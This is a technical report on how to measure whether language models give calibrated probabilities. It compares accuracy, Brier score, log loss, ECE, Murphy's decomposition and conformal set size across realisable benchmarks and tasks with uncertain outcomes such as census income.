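A target of 0.5 doesn't distinguish between the forecasters at 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99. The targets that Kalai and colleagues used distinguish the forecaster at 0.99 from the other two, but they can't distinguish 0.51 from 0.70 because both lie between the targets of 0.5 and 0.75. Adding a target of 0.6 separates all three.

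With enough targets, this becomes a test of the probability itself. Use the version that pays t points for abstaining, and average the score over targets spread evenly from 0 to 1. A forecaster with confidence c answers at every target below c and collects the abstention reward at every target above it. If the true chance is p, the average expected score is

p · c + (1 − c²)/2,

which is highest only when c = p. The three forecasters would average about 0.727, 0.745 and 0.703, so the truthful one would win. This average ranks forecasters in the same order as the Brier score, the mean squared difference between the stated probability and the outcome.

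This method is laborious because each confidence target needs its own run of the benchmark. It also assumes that the model applies the stated rule to its own confidence. A model that became more cautious whenever it read about a large penalty would produce a similar pattern of abstentions. On a question with several options, the method measures only the probability of the answer the model would give. A model that assigns four options probabilities of 0.40, 0.30, 0.20 and 0.10 would give the same replies as one that assigns them 0.40, 0.20, 0.20 and 0.20.

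### Ignorance and a fair coin

"I don't know" also doesn't show whether a model is uncertain because the outcome is random or because it lacks information. With a target of 0.75, a model that correctly estimates the odds of a fair coin toss should decline to predict the result, because neither heads nor tails has more than a 50% chance of being right. A model with no knowledge of Swahili should also decline to say whether "kichwa" means head or tail. The two replies are identical and get the same score, even though only the second model is missing information about its question.

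The same thing happens with the census question about income. If 60% of the men who fit a description earn more than $50,000, then at a target of 0.75 the best reply is "I don't know". A model that had learned the 60% would score no higher than one that had learned nothing about income. Asking about many such men at several targets would help, because the first model would answer at 0.5 and stop answering once the target passed 0.6. A lender who should lend only when the chance of repayment is above 0.9 is in effect setting a target of 0.9, and repayment is an uncertain outcome. So confidence targets can test whether a model quantifies outcome uncertainty if the questions have uncertain outcomes.

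The questions in SimpleQA and AA-Omniscience have settled answers, so a model that had learned the relevant fact would have no reason to abstain. Abstaining therefore reflects only model uncertainty, and penalising wrong answers cannot make these benchmarks test outcome uncertainty. Kalai and colleagues' framework excludes a related kind of uncertainty, in which the prompt doesn't determine which answer is right. In their example, someone asks about phones but means landlines. They suggest extending the theory to such cases in future work.

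## Which scores depend on the probabilities, and what do they miss?

An evaluator who can obtain a model's probabilities can score them directly from a single run, instead of running the benchmark at many confidence targets. Unlike accuracy, two common scores, the Brier score and log loss, are strictly proper. Other scores measure only calibration or only ranking, and a model with serious faults can get a perfect result on either kind.

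### The Brier score, log loss and KL divergence

The formula for the Brier score, for n cases with reports qᵢ, is

Brier score = (1/n) Σ (qᵢ − yᵢ)²,

where yᵢ is 1 if the event happened and 0 if it did not. The best possible score is 0 and the worst is 1. Log loss is the mean negative logarithm of the probability that the forecaster gave to what happened:

log loss = −(1/n) Σ [yᵢ log qᵢ + (1 − yᵢ) log(1 − qᵢ)].

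Lower scores are better here too. Guo and colleagues note that the score's expected value is lowest only when the model reproduces the true distribution of outcomes for each description.

Accuracy could not separate the three forecasters who report 0.51, 0.70 and 0.99 for an event with a true chance of 0.7. These scores can:

| Report | Expected accuracy | Expected Brier score | Expected log loss | KL divergence |
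|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.51 | 0.7 | 0.246 | 0.685 | 0.074 |
| 0.70 | 0.7 | 0.210 | 0.611 | 0 |
| 0.99 | 0.7 | 0.294 | 1.389 | 0.778 |

The truthful forecaster wins in every column except accuracy. For the Brier score, a little algebra shows why. If the true chance is p and the report is q, the expected score is

p(1 − q)² + (1 − p)q² = (q − p)² + p(1 − p).

The forecaster controls only the first term, which is zero when q = p. The second term, 0.21 here, comes from the uncertainty of the outcome.

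The last column is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, the part of the log loss that a better forecaster could avoid. For two outcomes it is

KL(p ‖ q) = p log(p/q) + (1 − p) log((1 − p)/(1 − q)).

Dai and colleagues average it over all the descriptions in a task to score models.

Log loss punishes extreme reports more heavily than the Brier score does. The forecaster at 0.99 exceeds the truthful forecaster's Brier score by about twice as much as the forecaster at 0.51 does, but exceeds the truthful forecaster's log loss by ten times as much. Log loss has no upper limit, so a single outcome to which the model gave zero probability makes the average infinite. For this reason, *CalArena* (Berta, Holzmüller and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark of methods for correcting a trained model's probabilities, uses the Brier score as its main measure.

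The Brier score barely penalizes large relative errors in the probabilities of rare events. Suppose an event has a 1% chance and a model reports 0.01%. The expected Brier score is only about 1% worse than the best possible, while the expected log loss is 65% worse. An insurer who used the model's probability to set premiums would collect only a hundredth of the expected claims.

### Two versions of ECE

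The expected calibration error (ECE) measures only calibration. It averages the calibration error across groups of cases, called bins, and gives more weight to bins with more cases. Researchers use two versions, which put different probabilities into the bins.

Cruz and colleagues use the risk score, which is the probability of the positive outcome:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) · |share of positives in Bₘ − average risk score in Bₘ|.

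Here |Bₘ| is the number of cases in bin m, and the sum runs over all the bins. Guo and colleagues instead use the model's confidence, which is the probability of whichever answer it chose:

ECE = Σ (|Bₘ|/n) · |accuracy in Bₘ − average confidence in Bₘ|.

*ConfidenceBench* applies this second formula to the confidence that a model states in words.

The two versions can give different results for the same model. Suppose a model gives half of a population a risk score of 0.8, and 90% of them turn out positive. It gives the other half 0.2, and 30% of them turn out positive. Every score is 0.1 too low, so the ECE of the risk scores is 0.1. The model's chosen answer for the first half is "yes", with 80% confidence, and it is right 90% of the time. Its chosen answer for the second half is "no", also with 80% confidence, and it is right 70% of the time. All the cases fall into one confidence bin,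 where average confidence and accuracy are both 80%, so the ECE of the chosen answers is zero.

With two outcomes and matching bins, the ECE of the chosen answers cannot exceed the ECE of the risk scores, because it merges each bin of low scores with the mirror-image bin of high scores, and errors in the two bins can cancel. With more than two options, it also ignores the probabilities of the answers the model did not choose. Berta and colleagues call calibration on the chosen answers top-class calibration. It is a weaker requirement than full calibration, which requires the probabilities of all the options to match the frequencies. A low ECE on chosen answers is therefore weak evidence about risk scores, and ECE figures from different studies are comparable only if the studies used the same version.

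### The constant forecaster

A population in which half the cases have a true chance of 0.9 and the other half 0.1 shows why ECE is not enough by itself. The table compares three forecasters, and includes the AUC, which measures ranking:

AUC = P(f(X₊) > f(X₋)) + ½ · P(f(X₊) = f(X₋)),

where X₊ is a randomly chosen positive case and X₋ a randomly chosen negative one.

| Reports for the two halves | ECE | AUC | Brier score | Log loss |
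|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 and 0.5 | 0 | 0.50 | 0.25 | 0.693 |
| 1 and 0 | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0.10 | infinite |
| 0.9 and 0.1 (the truth) | 0 | 0.90 | 0.09 | 0.325 |

The constant forecaster is calibrated but uninformative, like a model that gives everyone in the census sample 0.37. ECE scores it the same as the truthful forecaster and better than the forecaster who reports 1 and 0, although those reports at least show which half a case belongs to.

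AUC does not measure calibration, because it depends only on the order of the scores. A forecaster who reported 0.51 and 0.50 would also have an AUC of 0.90. Cruz and colleagues report both AUC and ECE because neither measures what the other does.

The Brier score and log loss both rank the true probabilities first, but they rank the other two forecasters in opposite orders. The overconfident forecaster comes a close second on the Brier score and last on log loss. Strict propriety guarantees only that the true probabilities come first. Since all models are flawed in practice, an evaluator who compares them may get a different ranking from each score.

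### Murphy's split of the Brier score

In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy divided the Brier score into three parts that explain this table. Take all the cases that received the same report rₖ. Let wₖ be their share of the population, oₖ the share of them that turned out positive, and ō the share of positives overall. The derivation in *Miscalibrated AI improves human calibration* (2026) starts with one such group, whose average Brier score is (rₖ − oₖ)² + oₖ(1 − oₖ), by the same algebra as before. Averaged over the groups, the second term equals ō(1 − ō) − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)². Hence

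Brier score = Σ wₖ(rₖ − oₖ)² − Σ wₖ(oₖ − ō)² + ō(1 − ō).

The first term, reliability, is an error despite its name, so lower is better. *Beyond Confidence* (2026), which applies the split to language models' self-assessments, describes ECE as a version of this term that uses absolute values instead of squares. The second term, resolution, measures how far the frequencies in the groups are from the overall average, and higher is better. The third term, uncertainty, depends only on the overall average, so no forecaster can change it.

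The three terms give 0 − 0 + 0.25 = 0.25 for the constant forecaster, 0.01 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.10 for reports of 1 and 0, and 0 − 0.16 + 0.25 = 0.09 for reports of the true probabilities. ECE corresponds only to the first term, so it does not measure the 0.16 of resolution that the constant forecaster lacks.

Murphy's "uncertainty" differs from what this report calls outcome uncertainty. The figure of 0.25 is the uncertainty for someone who knows only that half of all cases are positive. Once the description is known, each case has an outcome uncertainty of 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.09, which equals 0.25 minus the truthful forecaster's resolution.

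The third term is also a baseline. *Variance estimation for Brier Score decomposition* (2013) points out that it equals the Brier score of a forecaster who always reports the overall average, so a forecast is useful only if its resolution exceeds its reliability error. In the census test, 37% of people earned more than $50,000, so the baseline is 0.37 × 0.63 = 0.23. The instruction-tuned Gemma 7B scored 0.59, far worse than the baseline, despite its good ranking.

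*Reliability, Sufficiency, and the Decomposition of Proper Scores* (2008) extends the split to other strictly proper scores, including log loss. In the example, the uncertainty term for log loss is 0.693, and subtracting the truthful forecaster's resolution of 0.368 gives the 0.325 in the table.

### Why resolution matters in use

In *Confidence scores for gated automation of large language models*, Alves and Vermeersch (2026) tested the practical drawbacks of low resolution. They had Gemma 2 2B, a small Google model, answer 10,705 questions, nearly all about a passage in the prompt, and it got about 81% right. They compared eight ways to estimate the probability that an answer was correct.

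When the model stated its confidence along with the answer, the ECE was only 0.07, but the resolution was 0.012 and the stated confidence took only eight distinct values. A classifier that Alves and Vermeersch trained on the model's internal activity had a worse ECE, 0.22, but a better resolution, 0.064. If a company wanted 95% of the answers it accepted without human review to be correct, it could accept 62% of the answers using the classifier but none using the stated confidence.

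Poor calibration was also the easier fault to fix. Alves and Vermeersch applied Platt scaling, which fits a curve with two adjustable numbers to labelled examples. This reduced the classifier's ECE to 0.006 and its Brier score from 0.16 to 0.09, but left its AUC at 0.88. Rescaling of this kind cannot add resolution. The experiment used one small model and questions with settled answers, but the same arithmetic applies to uncertain outcomes.

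Berta and colleagues use the same fact to compare correction methods. A correction cannot add resolution, so any fall in the Brier score must come from better calibration. In nearly 2,000 experiments on tables and images, they found that methods which sort scores into bins did well on ECE but often made the Brier score worse. A developer who chose a method by its ECE might get less useful probabilities.

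*Foresight Arena* (2026), a benchmark that compares AI forecasting agents with market prices, also uses the split to determine whether an agent beat the market through better calibration or better separation of likely events from unlikely ones.

A low Brier score does not prove good calibration either, although *ConfidenceBench* treats the score as a measure of calibration. Its most accurate model, Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview, answered 82.7% of the questions correctly. A human volunteer with internet access and one minute per question answered 70.5% correctly. Their Brier scores were almost the same, at 0.103 for Gemini and 0.105 for the volunteer. If each had reported its overall accuracy as its confidence on every question, the scores would have been 0.143 and 0.208. The volunteer's confidence figures therefore improved on this baseline by 0.103 and Gemini's by only 0.040, so Gemini matched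 the volunteer's score largely because it answered more questions correctly.

Comparing models' Brier scores on *ConfidenceBench* is awkward because each model predicts whether its own answer is correct, so Murphy's uncertainty term varies from model to model. A model could even get a perfect Brier score by always choosing a wrong option and stating 0% confidence. The census test avoids both problems by asking every model for the probability of the same outcome.

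### Bins and sample size

ECE depends on how researchers choose the bins. *ConfidenceBench* uses ten bins, as do Cruz and colleagues, while Berta and colleagues use 15. *Rethinking Uncertainty Evaluation in Large Language Models* (Matta, Naphade and Zou, 2026) uses 20 for a related measure, the root-mean-square (RMS) calibration error. It squares the gaps before averaging them, which gives a binned version of Murphy's reliability term, and then takes the square root.

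Wide bins can hide errors. Suppose half the cases in the bin from 0.6 to 0.7 have a score of 0.61 and turn out positive 69% of the time, while the other half have a score of 0.69 and turn out positive 61% of the time. The average score and the overall frequency of positives are both 0.65, so the bin adds nothing to the ECE, although every score in it is wrong by 0.08.

Narrow bins contain few cases, so chance can produce gaps even when the model's probabilities are correct. If a model correctly gives 100 people a probability of 0.7, the share of positives will differ from 0.7 by about 0.04 on average. With ten people, the average difference is 0.11. ECE takes the absolute value of each gap, so these chance differences do not cancel across bins, and even a perfectly calibrated model will usually have an ECE above zero. This hardly affects the census test of 160,000 people, but it could considerably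 affect results on the 200 questions in *ConfidenceBench*. Smoothed versions of ECE remove the jumps at the edges of bins, but they also need many cases.

### Populations and groups

A calibration result holds for one model on one population. Suppose the share of cases with a true chance of 0.9 rises from half to 80%, and the rest still have a chance of 0.1. The frequency of positives then rises from 0.5 to 0.74, and the constant forecaster's ECE rises from 0 to 0.24. The truthful forecaster remains calibrated as long as the chances for each description stay the same.

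Alves and Vermeersch saw a similar effect when they applied their classifier to six unfamiliar sets of questions. It still ranked answers fairly well, with an AUC of 0.83. But at its original threshold of 0.5, the share of accepted answers that were correct fell from 95% to 88%.

Matta and colleagues argue that a model can be calibrated on a benchmark as a whole but badly miscalibrated on part of it. Their example is the set of questions that the model answers incorrectly. This is an unfair test, because even a forecaster who reported the true probabilities would look miscalibrated on questions selected for their wrong answers. The argument is stronger for parts that an evaluator can choose in advance, such as a topic or a group of people.

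Errors in such groups can cancel. If a model gives everyone a score of 0.6, and the outcome occurs for 80% of one half of the population and 40% of the other half, the ECE is zero although the model is wrong by 0.2 for both halves. Cruz and colleagues found large differences between groups for two of the models they tested on census data. The instruction-tuned Mixtral 8x22B gave Black respondents scores that were on average 0.17 lower than those it gave Asian respondents with the same true probability of a high income. For the instruction-tuned Yi 34B, the difference was 0.13.

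Multicalibration, which Hébert-Johnson and colleagues proposed in 2018, is a response to this problem. It requires calibration within every group in a chosen list, and the groups may overlap. Dai and colleagues measure violations as

max |E[1(X in G) · 1(f(X) in B) · (p\*(X) − f(X))]|,

where p\*(X) is the true probability, the function 1(·) is 1 if its condition holds and 0 otherwise, and the maximum is over all groups G and score bins B. In words, each combination of a group and a bin contributes its average error multiplied by its share of the population. The model that gives everyone 0.6 has a multicalibration error of 0.5 × 0.2 = 0.1 if the list includes the two halves.

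The result depends on which groups are listed, because errors can still cancel within any of them. Adding smaller groups brings the requirement closer to a correct probability for every description, but leaves fewer cases in each group. Because of the weighting, a large error for a small group also has little effect on the total. The measure is the largest of many noisy estimates, so even the true probabilities had an error above zero when Dai and colleagues estimated it from observed outcomes.

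### The part of the score that nobody can remove

Like accuracy, log loss alone cannot show whether a model is good, because an evaluator with real data doesn't know the irreducible part of the loss (the average entropy). A log loss of 0.611 is the best possible result for an event with a 0.7 chance, but a poor result in the population where the truthful forecaster gets 0.325. The Brier score has the same limitation.

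Differences between models are easier to interpret. If two models face the same cases, the irreducible part of the expected log loss is the same for both, so subtracting one model's loss from the other's leaves only the difference between their average KL divergences. The evaluator can then tell which model is closer to the truth by this measure, but not how close either one is.

Even this comparison may need many cases. When an event has a 0.7 chance of happening, the forecaster who reports 0.70 has an expected Brier score 0.036 better than the one who reports 0.51. It takes about 90 independent cases for this expected difference to reach twice its standard error. If the second forecaster reports 0.65 instead, it takes about 1,300.

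### Conformal set size and leaderboards

*Benchmarking LLMs via Uncertainty Quantification* (Ye, Yang and colleagues, 2024) proposes a different addition to accuracy leaderboards. It uses conformal prediction, which turns a model's probabilities into a set of options that contains the right answer at a chosen rate, such as 90%, and it measures uncertainty by the average size of these sets. If one model's sets average three options and another's average one at the same 90% rate, the first model counts as more uncertain.

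To build the sets, they hold back half of the questions. In the simpler of their two methods, they score each of these questions as 1 minus the probability the model gave to the right answer. They then find the threshold t that about 90% of the scores are at or below. (If the n scores are sorted from smallest to largest, t is the one at position 0.9(n + 1), rounded up.) For each new question, the set contains every option with a probability of at least 1 − t. If the new questions come from the same source as the held-back ones, the sets will contain the right answer at least 90% of the time on average, however bad the model's probabilities are, but bad probabilities make the sets larger.

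Ye and colleagues tested open models on five tasks with six options per question. In a task about the most likely continuation of an event, Qwen-14B was right 91.0% of the time and Yi-6B 76.5%, but Qwen-14B's prediction sets were slightly larger, averaging 2.02 options against 1.88. Across all five tasks, however, the six most accurate models ranked in the same order by accuracy and by set size, so using set size changed the overall ranking little.

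Set size does not measure calibration, because the threshold compensates for miscalibration. With two options, dividing the logits by any temperature leaves the scores in the same order, so the threshold moves with them and the sets stay the same. A forecaster who reports 0.99 and 0.01 therefore gets the same sets as one who reports 0.9 and 0.1. With more options, changing the temperature can alter the sets, but their average size still does not show whether events assigned a probability of 0.7 happen 70% of the time.

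For the same reason, large sets do not imply cautious probabilities. A model that often gave wrong answers a probability of 0.99 would need large sets to include the right answers, which would have very low probabilities. Ye and colleagues found that instruction-tuned Llama 2 models had larger sets than the base models, and concluded that this training tends to increase uncertainty, but overconfidence could also produce larger sets.

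At least one current leaderboard reports a score that depends on probabilities. Scale Labs publishes an RMS calibration error for Humanity's Last Exam, but it ranks models by accuracy. Because the exam's questions have settled answers, the calibration error reflects only how well a model judges its own knowledge.

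## Why do questions with one right answer hide miscalibration?

Reporting calibration error alongside accuracy only partly makes up for accuracy's weakness when each question has one right answer. Cruz and colleagues point out that on such benchmarks, an accurate model has to be highly confident to be calibrated. A model that is almost certain of everything can therefore look well calibrated as long as it is usually right.

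### How much overconfidence can a high accuracy hide?

The ECE of a model's chosen answers compares average confidence with accuracy in each bin. Suppose the model is overconfident in every bin. Every gap then has the same sign, so the absolute values make no difference and the weighted gaps add up to

ECE = mean confidence − accuracy.

Confidence cannot exceed 1, which gives the bound

ECE ≤ 1 − accuracy.

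Even if the model is underconfident in some bins, the overconfident bins cannot add more to the ECE than the share of questions the model gets wrong.

If a model reports 0.99 confidence in every answer and is right 97% of the time on a benchmark, its expected calibration error (ECE) is 0.02, which most readers would take as a sign of excellent calibration. On outcomes that it predicts correctly 70% of the time, the same model, still reporting 0.99, has an ECE of 0.29.

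The gap on the easy benchmark looks even smaller under a strictly proper score. If a model always reports the same confidence, the avoidable part of its Brier score is the square of the gap, or 0.0004 on the easy benchmark and 0.084 on the uncertain outcomes. The gap is also harder to detect when accuracy is high. A gap of 0.02 reaches twice its standard error only after about 290 independent questions, while a gap of 0.29 does so after about ten.

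Something similar happened with real questions when Ulmer, Gubri and colleagues (2024), in *Calibrating Large Language Models Using Their Generations Only*, asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 to state its confidence in each answer as a percentage. On TriviaQA, which asks trivia questions, it was right 85% of the time and its ECE was 0.01. On CoQA, which asks about a passage in the prompt, it was right 55% of the time and its ECE was 0.25. If it was overconfident throughout CoQA, its average confidence there was about 80%, compared with about 85% on TriviaQA, even though its accuracy was 30 points lower.

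Even GPT-3.5's good result on TriviaQA required little self-knowledge. Its Brier score was 0.13, and a forecaster who said 85% every time would have scored the same (0.85 × 0.15 ≈ 0.13). The model's confidence was also a weak guide to which answers were right (AUC 0.63). Ulmer (2024), in *On Uncertainty In Natural Language Processing*, concludes from these experiments that verbalised confidence can be well calibrated only on questions that are easy for the model, because models use a narrow and skewed range of confidence statements, and that nobody knows in advance which questions are easy.

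### Underconfidence and hard questions

The bound applies only to overconfidence. A model that is right 97% of the time but reports 60% confidence has an ECE of 0.37, so an easy benchmark can reveal underconfidence. Kalai and colleagues describe the extreme case, in which a model always answers correctly but always states 0% confidence, giving a calibration error of 100%.

Hard questions leave more room for overconfidence. *Humanity's Last Exam* (2025) presents 2,500 questions meant to be difficult for models that had nearly perfect scores on earlier tests. It reports that models, when prompted for an answer and a confidence from 0% to 100%, often gave wrong answers with high confidence.

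Scale AI, which publishes the leaderboard, calculates the RMS calibration error from these stated confidences. The Wikipedia article *Humanity's Last Exam* reproduces the company's figures from 18 February 2026, which predate the strongest models now available. The last column below is 100 minus the accuracy, which is roughly the calibration error of a model that gave the same answers but always stated 100% confidence.

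| Model | Accuracy (%) | Calibration error (%) | Error if always certain (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 46 | 50 | 54 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 34 | 46 | 66 |
| GPT-5 Pro | 32 | 49 | 68 |
| Kimi K2.5 | 24 | 67 | 76 |
| GLM 4.5 | 8 | 79 | 92 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 6 | 83 | 94 |
| Nova Pro | 4 | 80 | 96 |

All of these errors are large, so adding a calibration score to this exam does reveal a fault that accuracy does not. But the errors are hard to compare across models. Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview has a much lower error than Nova Pro, yet it is only 4 points below the figure for complete certainty, while Nova Pro is 16 points below. Claude Opus 4.6 is 20 points below. Gemini's lower error therefore seems to come largely from knowing more answers. (The last column is a reference point and not a strict maximum, because the RMS error gives extra weight to large gaps.)

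Newer models can also be overconfident when the questions are hard enough. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (2026) tested models that answer questions as agents and asked them how confident they were. GPT-5.6 Sol stated about 98% confidence and was right about 82% of the time. This 16-point gap is close to 18 points, the largest gap possible at that accuracy. Claude Fable 5 was close to calibrated on the clean version of the test and mildly overconfident on the version with buried evidence.

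These errors still concern only the models' knowledge of settled facts. A model could bring its calibration error on Humanity's Last Exam close to zero by learning the answers, while still stating 99% confidence about everything. It would then be badly overconfident about events with a 70% chance of happening.

### Wrong answer keys

A measured calibration error also depends on whether the answer key is correct. According to the Wikipedia article, the research organisation FutureHouse estimated in July 2025 that about 30% of the exam's answers to text-only chemistry and biology questions could be incorrect. The exam's team partly replicated this finding and said it hoped to revise the questions continuously.

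Suppose a model answers all of these questions correctly with 99% confidence, but 30% of the answers in the answer key are wrong. The model will match the key 70% of the time and have an ECE of 0.29, the same as the model that reported 0.99 for outcomes it predicted correctly 70% of the time. An evaluator who trusted the key would mistakenly call the first model overconfident, like the second.

The model could fit the faulty answer key better by lowering its confidence to 70%, but it would then be predicting how often the question writers made mistakes.

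### Two models that only uncertain outcomes can separate

The problem remains even with a perfect answer key and unlimited questions. Suppose model A reports the true probability for every description. Model B applies temperature scaling to A's probabilities with T = 0.18, which turns 0.70 into 0.99.

When a question has one right answer, A gives that answer a probability of 1 and every other answer 0. Temperature scaling leaves 1 and 0 unchanged, so A and B report identical probabilities on these questions. Both have perfect accuracy, a Brier score of 0 and an ECE of 0. But for an event with a 70% chance, A reports 0.70 and B reports 0.99. They differ whenever the outcome is uncertain, except when all the possible outcomes are equally likely, and a slightly different B could get those cases wrong too.

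Any score on questions with settled answers depends only on the probabilities the model gives for those questions, so two models that give the same probabilities get the same score, whichever scoring method is used. Cruz and colleagues conclude that realisable tasks, in which each question has one right answer, cannot reveal the differences they found between models on uncertain census outcomes.

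The same network produces a language model's probabilities for capitals and for incomes, so training that teaches it to assign 70% to facts it has only partly learned might also teach it to assign 70% to chance events. This may well happen in some models, but checking whether a model generalises this way requires testing it on uncertain outcomes.

### Why entropy works as a warning when there is one right answer

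Researchers have relied on questions with one right answer to test both models and methods for measuring uncertainty. A popular method draws several answers from a model, groups those with the same meaning, and calculates the entropy of the distribution over groups. High entropy is a sign that the model may be unable to answer correctly. Tomov and colleagues explain why this method works on ordinary benchmarks and show that it can fail elsewhere.

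Their analysis starts from the split of cross-entropy into the entropy of the true distribution, H(p\*), and the divergence KL(p\* ‖ p). If a question has a single right answer y\*, then H(p\*) = 0 and

KL(p\* ‖ p) = −log p(y\*).

The divergence now depends only on the probability the model assigns to the right answer, and two theorems connect it to the entropy of the model's distribution.

By the first theorem, high entropy guarantees a large divergence. If a question has two possible answers and the model's entropy is at least 0.673, the entropy of probabilities 0.6 and 0.4, then neither answer can have a probability above 0.6. The divergence is therefore at least −log 0.6 ≈ 0.51, whichever answer is right.

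Low entropy gives a weaker guarantee, because a model can be confident and wrong. If the entropy is at most 0.199, the top answer has a probability of at least 0.95. The divergence is then at most 0.05 if that answer is right and at least 3.0 if it is wrong. A model with a small average loss can't be confidently wrong often. For example, if its average loss is 0.2 and 80% of its predictions are this confident, the theorem implies that at least 91% of those confident predictions have a divergence of 0.05 or less.

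A related method asks several different models the same question and measures their disagreement as mutual information. Mutual information cannot exceed the entropy of the models' averaged prediction, so when there is one right answer, strong disagreement also guarantees a large divergence.

### Why the warning fails when several answers are possible

If the true distribution is spread over several answers, a model that has learned it perfectly can have high entropy, even though its divergence from that distribution is zero. A model that is certain of one answer has zero entropy, but its divergence may be large. Disagreement between models can mislead in the same way. Suppose three answers are equally likely and each of three models is certain of a different one. The models disagree as much as possible, but averaging their predictions gives each answer its correct probability of one third.

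Tomov and colleagues also prove a more general result, which they call non-identifiability. For any distribution p that a model outputs over K answers, the divergence is zero if the true distribution equals p, and at least log K if the answer with the lowest probability under p is always right. For example, if a model assigns probabilities of 0.6 and 0.4 to two answers, the divergence is 0 if those are the true probabilities and −log 0.4 ≈ 0.92 if the second answer is always right.

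An evaluator cannot calculate a model's error from its own distribution alone, whatever formula they use, so they have to collect outcomes for many similar cases.

Miscalibration is hard to measure when an evaluator doesn't know how much outcome uncertainty a question has. If the evaluator knew that all the answers were equally likely, they could calculate the divergence between the model's distribution and the true one directly from the model's probabilities. Ordinary benchmarks provide this kind of knowledge implicitly, because each question has one right answer and so a true entropy of zero.

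### MAQA\* and AmbigQA\*

To test their theory, Tomov and colleagues needed questions with known distributions over answers. They adapted two existing sets of questions with several answers into MAQA\* (468 questions) and AmbigQA\* (2,553 questions).

First, they used GPT-4.1 mini to rewrite each question to ask for one answer, as in "What is one essential component of the fire triangle?" They then searched about 65 million passages of English Wikipedia for those that contain both a keyword from the question and one of the answers. Another language model checked whether each passage states the fact. They used each answer's share of the confirmed passages as its "true" probability.

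For the fire triangle, there were 31 passages for heat, 32 for fuel and 25 for oxygen, giving probabilities of 0.35, 0.36 and 0.29. For a question asking for one princess in the film *Frozen*, 188 passages named Elsa and 91 named Anna, giving probabilities of 0.67 and 0.33.

They tested the base and instruction-tuned versions of Llama 3.1 8B, Gemma 3 12B and Qwen 2.5 14B, using TriviaQA for comparison. To estimate a model's distribution, they drew 30 answers per question and grouped them by meaning. They then measured concordance, which is how often a method assigns more uncertainty to whichever of two questions has the larger model divergence. Random guessing gives 0.50. The table shows results for the base version of Gemma 3 12B, except for the last row, which combines the three base models.

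| Method | TriviaQA | MAQA\* | AmbigQA\* |
|---|---|---|---|
| Entropy of sampled answers | 0.91 | 0.55 | 0.66 |
| Probability of the likeliest answer | 0.79 | 0.53 | 0.64 |
| Small network trained on the model's internal activity | 0.73 | 0.59 | 0.62 |
| Disagreement among three models | 0.85 | 0.51 | 0.58 |

Across all models and methods, concordance ranged from 0.65 to 0.91 on TriviaQA, from 0.49 to 0.65 on MAQA\* and from 0.56 to 0.67 on AmbigQA\*. Tomov and colleagues describe results on the two new datasets as close to random. That description fits MAQA\* better than AmbigQA\*, where many questions have a true entropy near zero and the old guarantees nearly hold. For the questions with the highest true entropy, the usual relationship was reversed, and higher apparent uncertainty went with a smaller divergence.

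Between the 1-billion- and 27-billion-parameter versions of Gemma 3, the concordance of the entropy method rose from 0.78 to 0.93 on TriviaQA but fell from 0.69 to 0.52 on MAQA\*. Small models often didn't know any of the answers and gave many different wrong ones, so their high entropy indicated ignorance. The larger models had learned more of the true distribution of answers, and their entropy increasingly reflected that distribution. A researcher with only TriviaQA would have concluded that the method works better on larger models.

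### How much do the Wikipedia counts prove?

The counts seem fairly robust. Tomov and colleagues repeated the procedure with two other large collections of text and got similar distributions and concordance. When they allowed for random error in the counts, the entropy method did even worse on MAQA\*, falling to 0.50 under the most cautious assumption.

The Wikipedia counts may not be the right target. Heat, fuel and oxygen are all correct answers, so a model that always says "heat" is never wrong. Its divergence is large only because it doesn't name the three components in the same proportions as Wikipedia. If a model gives a 60% chance that a man earns over $50,000, census records for the population can show that the estimate is wrong, but no comparable data could show that "heat" should get 35%. Tomov and colleagues defend the counts with evidence that models' output probabilities correlate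 with how often facts appear in training text, but they acknowledge that nobody has shown that a language model would approach this distribution even with unlimited data.

The experiment is therefore strong evidence that common uncertainty measures depend on there being one right answer, but weaker evidence about how models handle chance events. Tomov and colleagues point out that census questions have the opposite limitation, since they come with recorded outcomes but no known true distribution.

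*MAQA* (Yang, Yoo and Lee, 2024), an earlier study of questions with several answers, reached a milder conclusion. Yang, Yoo and Lee wrote or adapted 2,042 questions that ask for every right answer, such as all the judges in the first season of *Britain's Got Talent*. Tomov and colleagues later drew the questions for MAQA\* from this set. On questions about world knowledge, entropy separated right from wrong answers with an average AUC of 0.75 when there was one right answer and 0.68 when there were several. For another method, which checks whether a model gives the same reply each time, the AUC fell only from 0.81 to 0.79.

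The different tasks probably explain much of the contrast. A model that knows all the judges can give the same complete list every time, so varying lists still suggest that a model is unsure. But if it has to name just one judge, it may vary its answer even though it knows them all.

### Does calibration on facts carry over to uncertain outcomes?

A direct test would give the same models both kinds of question, ask for their probabilities in the same way, and check whether the models best calibrated on facts were also best calibrated on outcomes. *ConfidenceBench* provides indirect evidence by comparing models' calibration on four kinds of multiple-choice question, with 50 questions of each kind: spatial reasoning, precise arithmetic, recalling a particular word from a well-known text, and "unknowable" details, such as the colour of a kiosk on a certain street corner in Madrid on 1 April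 2026.

Calibration did not carry over well between kinds of question, even within this benchmark. Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite was severely overconfident on the spatial and word-recall questions but slightly underconfident on the unknowable ones. Lowering its confidence on every question would have improved its calibration on the first two kinds and worsened it on the third.

The best-calibrated models were also somewhat underconfident on the unknowable questions. They tended to give a confidence of 25%, the chance of guessing one of four options at random, but were right considerably more often. Their answers apparently drew on information about which options were likely, but their stated confidence did not include it. Similarly, a model might treat an income as uncertain and report 50% without using the information it has about incomes.

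The kiosk still had a definite colour, so none of these questions involves outcome uncertainty in the sense of the census test. The results also come from only 50 questions of each kind. They are a reason to doubt that good calibration transfers automatically, but they do not show how strongly calibration on facts is related to calibration on uncertain outcomes.

### What each combination of metric and task can test

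An evaluator who wants to know whether a model can tell a 70% chance from a 99% chance needs both a proper score and outcomes that really are uncertain. The other combinations are still useful for other purposes:

| | Realisable task: one right answer | Unrealisable task: uncertain outcomes |
|---|---|---|
| **Accuracy** | Whether the model ranks the right answer first | Whether the model picks the likelier outcome for each description, whatever probability it assigns |
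| **Proper score** (Brier score or log loss) | What the model knows, and how well its confidence separates what it knows from what it doesn't | Which of two models has probabilities closer to the true ones, including those between 0 and 1 |

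## What happens when models predict outcomes that are uncertain?

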